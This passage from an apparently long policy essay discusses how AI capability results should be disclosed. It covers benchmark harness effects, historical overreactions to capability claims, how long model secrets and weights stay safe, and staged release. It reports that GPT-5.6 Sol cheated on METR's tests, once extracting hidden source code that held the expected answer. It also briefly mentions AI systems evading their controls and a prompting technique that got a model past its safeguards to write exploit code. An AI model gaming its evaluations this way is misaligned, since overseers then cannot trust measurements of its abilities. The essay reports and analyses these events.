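Many readers took this as an argument for secrecy. In a reply with the same main title, *Social Value of Public Information*, Svensson (2006) used the original model to show that the harmful cases are unusual. A small increase in public precision does harm only if the ratio of public to private precision is below (2r − 1) × (1 − r), which is never more than one eighth. In the example, the ratio is one third and the limit is 0.08. Publication reduces the average squared error from 0.33 to 0.31, so the governments are slightly better off for having seen the score, even though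 they overreact to it.

In *Social Value of Public Information*, their response to Svensson, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted his conclusions but pointed out that publishing is harder to justify when the coordination motive, *r*, is strong. Publishing is better than silence only if the public precision exceeds (2*r* − 1) × the private precision. This threshold is 0.6 in the example, but it would be 2.4 if *r* were 0.9. The results can also change if the public and private estimates share an error, for instance because everyone believes the same mistaken conventional wisdom. AI experts may share an error in this way if they all rely on the same few benchmarks.

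Everyone in the model knows how precise the public estimate is, whereas people who see a bare test score have to guess. Suppose the allied governments assume that the score is as precise as their own intelligence, when it is really only a third as precise. They would then give it a weight of 0.71 and prepare for a lead of 7.7 months. The formulas give these results:

| Situation | Weight on the score | Average squared error |
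|---|---|---|
| Nobody publishes a score | 0 | 0.33 |
| Governments give the score its proper weight | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| They also want to match one another | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| They also overrate the score's precision | 0.71 | 0.54 |

In this example, disclosing the score without its context is considerably worse than disclosing nothing, while disclosing it with context is better. The figures are invented, and nobody has measured how strongly governments want to match each other on AI. The model also treats doing too much and doing too little as equally bad, although a government can reverse some mistakes more easily than others.

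The model offers some support for telling only a few people. Svensson mentions later work by Cornand and Heinemann in which more public information helps, under certain conditions, if not everyone receives it. This supports confidential disclosure only if the recipients learn how precise the number is.

### One AI system with several scores

ARC-AGI-3 is ARC Prize's benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions. The organisation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another. The main difference was the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages what the model remembers.

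ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The choice of harness affected scores more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best result in the Standard harness.

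Both scores are accurate, but they are useful for different purposes. A rival can use the 62.7% to judge how far behind it is, because its own model can take the test under the same conditions. The 99.9% is more useful to a regulator that wants to know what customers could do with Astra, because any developer can use the features that produced it. If a pacing agreement banned models that score above 80% on this test without naming a harness, the parties could argue indefinitely about whether the ban covered Astra.

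The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news of the 99.9% score spread without this explanation. News reports, including The Next Web's own, compared it with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the Standard harness. The comparison suggested a jump of 92 percentage points, but under the same conditions the jump was 55 points, which is still very large. OpenAI already knew how much these features mattered, since its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described their effect on Sol in July.

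ARC Prize published both scores, with a full table, on the day Astra launched, and said it was not claiming that Astra had reached human-level general intelligence. This context was public from the start, but people left it out when they repeated the number. A developer that publishes a careful report cannot assume that news coverage will include the context.

METR (2026) had a different difficulty when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on how METR counted such attempts:

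| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | None given, as this is beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about the same as the figure for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. A foreign government that heard only the larger figure might think OpenAI could already hand whole research projects to its model. METR did not consider either figure robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

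The cheating is useful information, because a model that breaks into its own test has some skill at hacking, and its owner cannot safely leave it to work alone. A government that saw only one of the three time horizons would not learn about the cheating.

Readers also need to know who controlled the report. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says the review covered only confidentiality and did not change its conclusions.

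### The missile gap

Four cases show how governments and markets have reacted to capability claims. The important points in each are the disclosure, the missing context, who reacted, what emerged later, and whether private notice would have helped.

In August 1957, the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States, and two months later it launched Sputnik. Both achievements were real, but Khrushchev later exaggerated Soviet missile production, boasting that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He did not disclose that the Soviet armed forces had hardly any missiles ready to fire.

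American politicians, journalists and Air Force officers reacted to what they called the missile gap, a supposed Soviet lead in missiles. A secret report to President Eisenhower had warned of it, and the *Washington Post* published the main points in December 1957. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. Eisenhower doubted that it existed, partly because American U-2 spy planes had found no sign of a large missile force. But the flights were secret, so he could not use the photographs to reassure the public. The flights also covered only part of the Soviet Union and could not rule out missiles elsewhere.

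Satellite photographs had largely shown by September 1961 that the missile gap did not exist, but the American build-up continued. In a 1967 speech, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary since 1961, said that the country had more nuclear strength than it needed and would have built less if it had known Soviet plans better. By his account, the build-up was an overreaction. But he and Kennedy chose the final number of missiles after they knew there was no gap, so pressure from Congress and the armed forces, and worry about future Soviet production, must explain part of the build-up.

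Moscow was unlikely to give private notice, because Khrushchev benefited from looking strong. Eisenhower's government could tell American politicians more, and the CIA did brief Kennedy in the summer of 1960, but he kept campaigning on the missile gap. Accounts differ on how plainly the briefers addressed it. Kennedy was winning votes with the issue, so he had little reason to ask for more detail.

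### The DeepSeek market fall

On 27 January 2025 the American chipmaker Nvidia lost 17% of its value, almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss by any company up to then. A week earlier the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American models on several tests. Investors had also heard that DeepSeek had trained a leading model for less than $6 million. If so little money was enough, American companies might need fewer of Nvidia's chips.

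The cost figure came from DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3, the model on which it built R1. The final training run used 2.788 million chip-hours, which came to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The report stated that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out staff costs and the cost of buying the chips. Within days, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips over its history.

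The context had therefore been public for a month, in the same document as the number. Many investors probably never read it. Those who did still had a reason to sell if they expected others to panic, as Morris and Shin describe.

Nvidia's shares rose by about 9% the next day and reached a new record in June. Alphabet and Amazon announced larger spending plans within two weeks of the fall, so the feared drop in demand did not happen. These events suggest that investors overreacted but do not prove it, because later good news also raised the price. Investors did learn that a Chinese laboratory with inferior chips was not far behind its American competitors, which was bad news for those companies.

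Confidential disclosure would have done little to prevent the overreaction to DeepSeek's R1. Anyone could download the model, so DeepSeek had no secret to share with rivals first, and privately notifying a few investors would have let them profit at everyone else's expense. A headline that gave the cost of "the final training run" instead of "the model" would have helped more.

### The official reaction to Claude Mythos

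In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws, and it limited who could use the model. Officials could not tell from the announcement how soon other developers would have similar models, how many of the flaws attackers would exploit, or whether maintainers could repair so many at once.

The US government reacted with the executive order of June 2026, a sharp change for an administration that had removed its predecessor's AI rules and promised in July 2025 to cut more regulation. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, lists Mythos as one of several causes, along with evidence of AI systems evading their controls and a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Klare adds that experts soon realised other companies, some of them Chinese, had similar capabilities or would have them shortly.

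The response was moderate. Participation was voluntary. According to the Brennan Center, President Trump had rejected an earlier draft that gave the government 90 days to review each model, rather than 30, because he feared it would hold back innovation.

By November it was clear that officials had been right to worry about the number of flaws. CNA's *Patching in the AI age* (2026) reports that Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. Across the industry, people had publicly disclosed about 100,000 vulnerabilities that year, and attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them.

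That is about 1.4%, but the rest were not necessarily harmless, since some attacks go unnoticed and quick repairs may have prevented others. Even so, a company with a small security team gains little from hearing that there are thousands of new flaws unless it also learns which to fix first. Several experts told CNA that companies were rushing emergency repairs into important systems without full testing, and that this was probably a major cause of recent failures in banking, travel and office software.

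Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) found that officials had publicly tied only one of several outages to a flaw discovered with AI. That outage affected an internal communications system at the National Security Agency while the agency was installing repairs. Microsoft blamed its outage on an earlier network upgrade, JPMorgan Chase on a software bug, and the aviation regulator on a flood of data from routers in Texas and Arkansas. People who attribute every failure to AI may be overreacting.

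On the evidence so far, the order was not an overreaction, although some of the hasty repairs may have been. Private notice could help with the repairs by giving maintainers time to test a fix before the public learns of the flaw. Private notice alone might not have produced the order, though. Anthropic was already working with several agencies, but the administration had shown little interest in regulating AI before the capability became public.

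### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A private report started the events that led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 with strong safeguards, and gave selected partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

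After the US government heard about this report, the Commerce Department issued its directive on 12 June. The directive barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter did not explain the danger and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence.

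The most important missing fact was what other models could do. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit code. If this is correct, foreign attackers could get elsewhere anything the ban kept from them.

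By the time the government lifted the ban, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked more harmless requests from programmers.

Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which wanted to sell its product again. The company also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. The government has not published its own explanation, and officials may have had other evidence. The Brennan Center notes that some people wondered whether Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon played a part, though allies of the administration denied that it had. If it did, the Amazon report was partly a pretext, and better context would not have prevented the ban.

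On the public evidence, however, this is the clearest overreaction of the four. Before acting, the government could have checked the main missing fact by running the same prompts on a few other models. CAISI had the skills to do this, probably within days. If the other models had failed, the government would have had a stronger case for the ban.

The overreaction happened even though the information was private from the start. Supporters of confidential disclosure expect informed recipients to respond more calmly than the public, but officials who secretly receive a finding without context are no better informed than newspaper readers. They may be worse off, since outside experts cannot correct them until after they have acted. It would have helped if Anthropic had seen the report first and sent officials its comparison with other models.

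Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies have since begun drafting a common scale for rating techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. The proposed criteria are how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack would still need, and how easily others could obtain the technique. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on advantage over existing tools and low on the range of attacks it helps with. If the government had considered these two points on 12 June, it would have had much less reason to act that evening.

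### When alarm is useful

Advocates of publication can argue that if governments normally do too little about AI, a response that looks too large for one test result may be about right for the danger as a whole. Alarm over Sputnik led the United States to create NASA and spend much more on science education, and few Americans now regret either. Alarm over Mythos helped bring about government testing and a clearinghouse for software flaws. Even the Fable 5 ban was followed by a better filter, the draft scale and a promise from Anthropic to tell the government quickly about serious weaknesses in its safeguards.

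The talks with China may belong on this list. The United States and China agreed to start them in May 2026, about a month after Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do, and a shared fear of such models would be a good reason for rivals to meet. But the leaders had other reasons to hold a summit, and we can't tell from the timing alone how much Mythos mattered. Officials on both sides may also have learned enough from private briefings and intelligence to want talks even without public alarm.

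Publicity gets governments' attention, but it does not ensure that they respond in the most useful way. Mother Jones reported that while the Trump administration was drawing up its new policy on Mythos, it proposed to cut $700 million from the programmes of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which had lost more than 1,000 employees since Trump took office. Alarm over the missile gap did prompt the United States to act, but much of its response was to build missiles it did not need. Repeated false alarms may also lead people to ignore a real one.

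A disclosure can be just as alarming with context. The like-for-like comparison of Astra with the previous model still shows a very large advance, and a government that understands that comparison has better reason to act than one that has seen only the 99.9% figure.

### What to include with a result

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends openness by default, with more detail for trusted bodies and developers than for the public. Evaluators should withhold test questions that a developer could train on, dangerous technical content, and prompts that bypass safeguards. They can still describe in general terms how they built and checked the test.

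The most important context should be in the same sentence as the score, since people will repeat the score without the rest of the report. The invented laboratory could say that its model found thirty of forty known flaws with two hundred attempts and a hint, and six with one attempt and no hint. The laboratory should also date its figures and explain any changes to them. The Next Web reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its Astra announcement after publishing it, and that one expert wants companies to state what they changed.

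A disclosure of a test result should cover at least these points:

- what the test was for, and whether it represents an ordinary user or a determined attacker
- the exact version of the model, its harness and settings, and whether its safeguards were on
- the number of attempts, the hints and tools, the computing budget, and how the testers counted cheating
- the range of uncertainty, which for thirty out of forty is roughly 60% to 86%
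- how earlier models, and models that anyone can already use, perform under the same conditions
- who ran the test, who paid for it and who could have blocked the report
- what the developer still does not know, and what it is doing about the danger

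## How long software capabilities can be kept secret

Telling only a few people about a capability is useful only while it stays secret. The laboratory in the invented case has three secrets: the existence of its model, its methods for training and testing the model, and the weights. It could lose each in a different way, so an agreement might safely rely on one staying secret but not another.

### The existence of a model

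Anyone who knows that a model exists can reveal it in a single sentence, or by accident. In March 2026, Anthropic left nearly 3,000 unpublished files publicly searchable because its blog system made uploads public by default, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. One file was a draft announcement of Claude Mythos that described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic then confirmed that early customers were testing a new model. Rivals therefore learned of Mythos and its claimed cyber capabilities before the official announcement in April.

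OpenAI's o1 was only partly secret during the ten months before its release in September 2024, because rivals knew roughly what OpenAI was trying to do, though not how. Reuters reported in November 2023 that some OpenAI staff believed a project called Q* was a breakthrough, and later linked the project to the work that led to o1.

Users may also use a new model before its developer announces it. Microsoft's Bing chatbot ran on GPT-4 for five weeks before OpenAI announced it. A halt in publication can also reveal a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

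These are cases that came to light, so they do not show how often laboratories succeed in hiding a model.

### Training and elicitation methods

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), lists 44 ways to obtain a laboratory's methods without permission. The experts consulted for the report worried most about former employees, recruits planted by a rival, and staff who say too much at a conference or a party. They thought that even an amateur with $1,000 could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems or former staff.

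A valuable method can be explained in very few words. Workshop participants said that the central idea of the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. A training process that takes tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to leak. In the invented case, a tester could describe the main points of the elicitation method over dinner, but probably not the whole training process.

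Thieves can also steal written records of methods. According to US prosecutors, Google engineer Linwei Ding began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account in May 2022. Google did not discover this until late 2023. Companies also sometimes publish methods by mistake. Days after the Mythos leak, Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). Such code can show rivals how a developer gets good results from a model, although it does not contain the model.

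A secret method can also lose its value without leaking, if others discover it independently. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented an encryption method. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology rediscovered it and published it in 1977. GCHQ kept Cocks's work secret until 1997, but its exclusive advantage from the method lasted only about four years.

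AI methods can spread faster when a product reveals what is possible. OpenAI hid most of the text in which o1 reasoned through problems, but anyone could see that longer reasoning gave better answers. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, and published its method. The US government says DeepSeek trained R1 partly on the outputs of American models, while DeepSeek's researchers have denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. Knowing exactly when R1 matched o1 would not tell outsiders how much DeepSeek had copied and how much it had worked out itself.

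Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A secret method that halves the computing power needed for training therefore gives its owner a lead of roughly eight months of ordinary progress. That lead disappears after about eight months if rivals' later methods replace the secret one, but if the owner can combine the secret method with those later methods, the lead lasts until somebody steals or rediscovers the method.

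### Weights and unnoticed theft

Copying a trained model costs almost nothing. An internet connection of one gigabit per second can transfer a terabyte of weights in a little over two hours. A nuclear inspector can discover a theft by finding eight kilograms of plutonium missing, but a laboratory cannot detect copying this way because the original weights stay in place.

Someone who steals a model can also run it privately and never release it. According to an account in The Washington Times (2024), a security official at a leading laboratory said in 2024 that the laboratory was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled its work. The consultants who reported the conversation were puzzled that anyone would expect a spy to put a stolen model on a public leaderboard.

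The best-known leaks of weights came to light because somebody posted the files online. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the weights were on a public forum about a week later. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked a model that Mistral had shared. Both leaks involved people outside the company that had trained the model, which suggests that any plan to share weights in confidence risks a leak.

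RAND (2024) set out five security levels for weights in *Securing AI Model Weights*, based partly on interviews with 32 experts. Each level should stop attacks of a certain size:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough limit of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
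| SL3 | Criminal groups and disloyal staff | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading states | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Most of the highest-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The figures describe outside attackers. A disloyal employee has far less money but starts with access.

At SL3, a laboratory limits the number of people with access and makes them use software that prevents easy copying. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At 100 kilobytes per second, for example, stealing a terabyte over that connection would take about 116 days, which gives guards time to notice. The limit would do little to protect a method, because a ten-page description could leave in under a second. At SL5, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection except when customers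 are using the model. RAND said in 2024 that no laboratory could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

Outsiders have only a rough idea of how secure laboratories are now. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She added that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which SL2 forbids. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from 2026, put the leading companies at roughly SL3. Both estimates are personal judgements. Anthropic has described a security standard that should stop most attackers but not state programmes that specifically target the company.

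The commentary also lists breaches that required little skill. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026, on the day Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to selected organisations, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach the model. Gaining use of a model is less serious than obtaining its weights, because the developer can cut off the users. But the incident shows how quickly access can spread beyond a small group of recipients.

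Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first revision of a detailed *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in May. Laboratories can build towards the standard, but its publication does not mean that any of them meets it. If the leading laboratories are at SL3, a capable state could probably steal their weights with an operation of the size that SL4 is designed to stop. RAND estimates that the top states can each run more than 100 such operations a year. The United States and China would therefore be unwise to base an agreement on the assumption that either country's weights are safe from the other.

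### Distillation through the product

Once a developer sells access to a model, rivals can copy some of its abilities without breaking into the developer's systems. In a method called distillation, they send the model many questions and train their own model on the answers.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling US companies' AI models on an industrial scale. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), alleges that since at least late 2024 the companies have extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process, over millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. That suggests on the order of a thousand tokens per exchange, so a single exchange could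 easily pass for normal use. The agencies say the companies used unofficial resellers to hide their locations and spread the work over many paid accounts. They also believe the Chinese government probably knew.

China called the accusation "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The US agencies work for a government that is competing with China, and their strongest claim, that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, is harder to prove than the claim that it took place. DeepSeek and others have also published their own improvements. Distillation is not limited to Chinese companies either, since Elon Musk has admitted that xAI trained on OpenAI's output, as Moon (2026) notes in *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American*.

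A rival can distill a model only once it can use it, so the invented laboratory's unreleased model is safe from distillation until the laboratory gives customers or testing partners access. Even then, the distilled model learns only the abilities shown in the answers it is trained on, and the rival still needs chips and a good model to start from.

The agencies' proposed defences could make capability information less reliable. The agencies suggest that companies give users suspected of copying a model shallower reasoning, or switch them to a weaker model without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). A foreign government that tested an American product through an ordinary account might then measure the weaker model and underestimate the stronger one.

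### How soon open models catch up

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months from 2023 to 2025 and have trailed them by about four months since January 2026. UK AISI estimates a gap of four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks, which are closer to the invented case. These figures suggest how long a leading developer's performance stays exclusive but do not measure how long its secrets last.

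Suppose a laboratory finishes a model in January and releases it in April. The table shows how a foreign rival might respond.

| What the rival does | When the laboratory loses a secret | Gap that outsiders measure |
|---|---|---|
| Builds an equally good open model by itself and releases it in August | Never | Four months |
| Distils the product and releases an equally good open model in August | Gradually, from April | Four months |
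| Steals the weights in January, uses them privately and releases nothing | January | Still growing in August |

The same gap can therefore result from theft, copying or honest research, while a very damaging theft may not show up in the figures. The gap is also measured only from the model's public release. In this example, the laboratory had the capability for seven months before an open model matched it, but the measured gap is four months because the first three came before release.

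The benchmark gap between open and closed models can also understate the leader's advantage. An open model may match a closed one on a benchmark, perhaps because its developer trained it for that kind of test, and still do worse at real work. But another closed laboratory may be closer behind than any open model, so an agreement that depends on the leader's exclusive position has to consider the nearest rival of any kind.

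### What rivals cannot easily copy or hide

A stolen method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Chips are hard to obtain in large numbers and hard to hide once they are running. If each chip and its share of the cooling uses about 1.4 kilowatts, a data centre with 100,000 chips draws 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellite images can show the buildings and cooling equipment, and a power company knows who its largest customers are. A rival can use this information to estimate how large a training run the data centre's owner could carry out.

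Skilled staff are scarce too, and some of their knowledge is tacit: they can use it but struggle to write it down. The sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser in the early 1970s. He found that none succeeded from published articles alone and that they needed contact with people who had already built one. Tacit skill probably protects AI methods less well, since working code records many small decisions that a laser's blueprint would leave out. Rivals still have a reason to hire experienced people, and when several of them change jobs, the news is often public.

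A thief can run stolen model weights on a small cluster of chips, although a chip shortage still limits how many copies they can run at once, and so how quickly they could carry out research or attacks. A shortage therefore protects training methods more than it protects trained models.

### How the number of people matters

A secret is also harder to keep when more people know it. Suppose that each person has a 0.2% chance of leaking it in a year, and that these chances are independent. The probability that it survives the year is 0.998 multiplied by itself once for each person:

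| People who know | Survives three months | Survives one year | Survives two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 90% | 82% |
| 500 | 78% | 37% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 37% | 2% | Less than 0.1% |

If 50 people at the hypothetical laboratory know about the model, they can probably keep it secret through a year of talks, but probably not if the negotiations add 450 officials, advisers, testers and foreign counterparts. Experts consulted by RAND disagreed about a similar question. Some said that model weights could not be secure unless a laboratory cut access to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

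The 0.2% is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it. In a 2016 paper on conspiracies, the physicist David Grimes used scandals that eventually came out to estimate a rate of about 0.0004% per person per year. At that rate, 500 people would keep a secret for a year more than 99% of the time. But he counted everyone who might have known, such as the whole staff of the National Security Agency, so the rate among people who did know was probably much higher. Staff at an AI company also change jobs often and do not usually risk prison by talking.

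The assumption of independence leaves out events that affect everyone at once. A dispute over safety, for example, might lead many employees to speak out in the same month. Suppose each person's yearly chance of leaking is 0.1% in nine years out of ten and 1.1% in the tenth, so the average is still 0.2%. A secret among 500 people then survives a year 55% of the time instead of 37%, because leaks cluster in the high-risk years. But it almost never survives a high-risk year, and negotiators may most need secrecy during a crisis that upsets staff.

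It also leaves out failures that do not depend on how many people know. If there is a 10% chance each year that a hacker or a wrong setting exposes the files, the chance that 50 people keep the secret for a year falls from 90% to 81%, and even a secret known to one person has less than a 90% chance of lasting the year. The Mythos draft leaked this way. People also differ in how much they know and how closely foreign spies watch them, so removing one careless executive from the group that knows may help more than removing twenty engineers.

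The harm from a leak depends on who already knows about the capability. If the hypothetical laboratory has told its foreign rival about the model in confidence, a leak matters only if it reaches others, such as attackers or new competitors. Thurnherr (2025) points out in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that leaked test results can direct such people towards research they had not thought promising.

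### What an agreement can rely on

The periods in the table below are rough judgements based on these cases. They apply to a leading laboratory with about the level of security that outsiders now attribute to the industry.

| Secret | How the laboratory is likely to lose it | How long it might last |
|---|---|---|
| The model exists | Talk, a careless upload, or users who notice | Weeks or months once hundreds of people know, and longer in a small group |
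| A simple method | Conversation, departing staff or independent discovery | Several months, and less if a public product gives a strong hint |
| A complex training process | Theft of code and documents, or the loss of a whole team | A year or more, though later methods may overtake it |
| Weights, against criminals | A disloyal employee or a careless recipient | Possibly the model's useful life |
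| Weights, against a determined state | Theft that nobody notices | No period that negotiators can safely assume |

An agreement should be able to hold even if a model's existence becomes public. The parties could write a public statement in advance, including the test conditions and comparisons, and publish it within hours of a leak. They could also agree that an accidental leak is not a breach. Otherwise a careless upload, or a tip to a journalist from someone who opposed the talks, could end them.

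The parties will still want to know who leaked. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list the "canary trap", in which a laboratory gives different people slightly different false information and sees which version leaks. Negotiators trying to establish trust can hardly send each other false results, but they could vary the wording in each copy and keep the figures the same.

An agreement that depends on one side's lead needs a review date within months. Bostrom's hypothetical developer needed six months to make its system safe. If open models match a released system in about four months, that developer would have to finish at least two months of the work before release or persuade its rivals to wait. Withholding the model would prevent rivals from distilling it through the product and give them a less clear target, but it would not stop their own research.

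A pause also leaves the model's weights on a server for longer. If a state has a 20% chance of stealing them in any year, the risk of theft during a six-month pause is about 11%. The laboratory can reduce this risk by storing the weights offline and letting fewer people access them, as long as its safety researchers don't need to use the model every day. Security should therefore be improved before the pause. Each side will also want assurance that the other has done this, which is hard to give when an inspector's visit can reveal secrets.

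## What staged release gains

A developer that cannot keep a capability secret for long can still decide who benefits from it first. In a staged release, the developer gives gradually wider groups access to a model, or to information about it, so that people who have to prepare get a head start on attackers.

A developer can separately stage access to a model, which controls who can use it, and information about the model, which controls who knows what it can do. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview publicly on the same day it restricted the model to chosen partners, so foreign rivals heard of the capability as soon as most defenders did. The hypothetical laboratory could instead tell its rival's negotiators the score in confidence and give no outsider access.

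| Choice | Access to the model | Information about it |
|---|---|---|
| Who comes first | People who can repair important software or test the safeguards | People who must act before the facts leak, such as maintainers, officials and negotiators |
| What starts the next stage | Better safeguards, a fixed date, or a rival's release of a similar model | Finished repairs, a signed agreement, a fixed date or a leak |
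| Who can stop it | The developer, or a government with power over it | The people who know, but only if all of them keep quiet |

A developer that runs the model on its own computers can return to an earlier stage of release by closing accounts. Mistakes in staging the release of information are harder to correct, because the developer cannot take back a fact it has disclosed, just as it cannot take back downloaded weights.

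### How people disclose software flaws

Staged release borrows from the practice of reporting a software flaw privately before publishing it. According to *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), the maker usually has 90 days to repair the flaw, and sometimes 30 more. If the maker repairs it sooner, the finder commonly waits about 45 days after the patch so that users can install it. The deadline also pressures makers who would otherwise postpone the repair.

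Landolt and colleagues give three conditions for this to work. Attackers must not already know about the flaw. The maker must patch it before someone else finds it. And most users must be able to update before attackers can work out the flaw from the patch. AI weakens all three, because many people can now search for the same flaws cheaply, and the time from a patch to a working attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

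Anthropic is shortening its disclosure deadlines. For flaws it reports from January 2027, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, with a possible 14-day extension. The target is seven days for flaws that attackers are already using. Shorter deadlines make sense if attackers will soon find the same flaws, but they give volunteer maintainers much less time. Anthropic also promises to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large number of reports.

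Delaying disclosure of a software flaw gives developers time to write a patch, which removes the flaw from every computer that installs it, but no patch can remove the general ability of AI models to find flaws. A developer can train its own model to refuse dangerous requests, but another developer may still build a model that accepts them. The capability is as dangerous after the delay as before, so any gain comes from using the time to protect what it threatens. Software can be protected fairly quickly, but if a model helped people design a pathogen, defenders might need years to develop vaccines and improve ventilation.

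The comparison better fits a technique that gets around a model's safeguards, since the developer can often block it. In *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, Anthropic proposed that developers tell each other about significant risks in their models, along with the remedies, much as security researchers report flaws.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model generated unusually fluent text for its time, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It therefore released the model in four sizes: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion on 5 November.

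In the meantime, OpenAI let a few research groups study the larger versions. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate how credible the models' text was, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's output about 95% of the time, which it thought was too low to rely on the detector alone. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

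In August, six months after the announcement and eleven weeks before OpenAI's final release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own model of the same size. They estimated that it would cost about $50,000 in cloud computing to train. OpenAI had held back its training data and the larger models, but a small team could follow the design it had published.

The delay gave researchers time to study the model, and each stage produced evidence for the next decision. Whether the delay prevented any harm is much less clear, because the feared misuse did not appear after the full release either. Copying a leading model today costs far more than $50,000, but many more organisations can afford it.

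### Claude Mythos Preview

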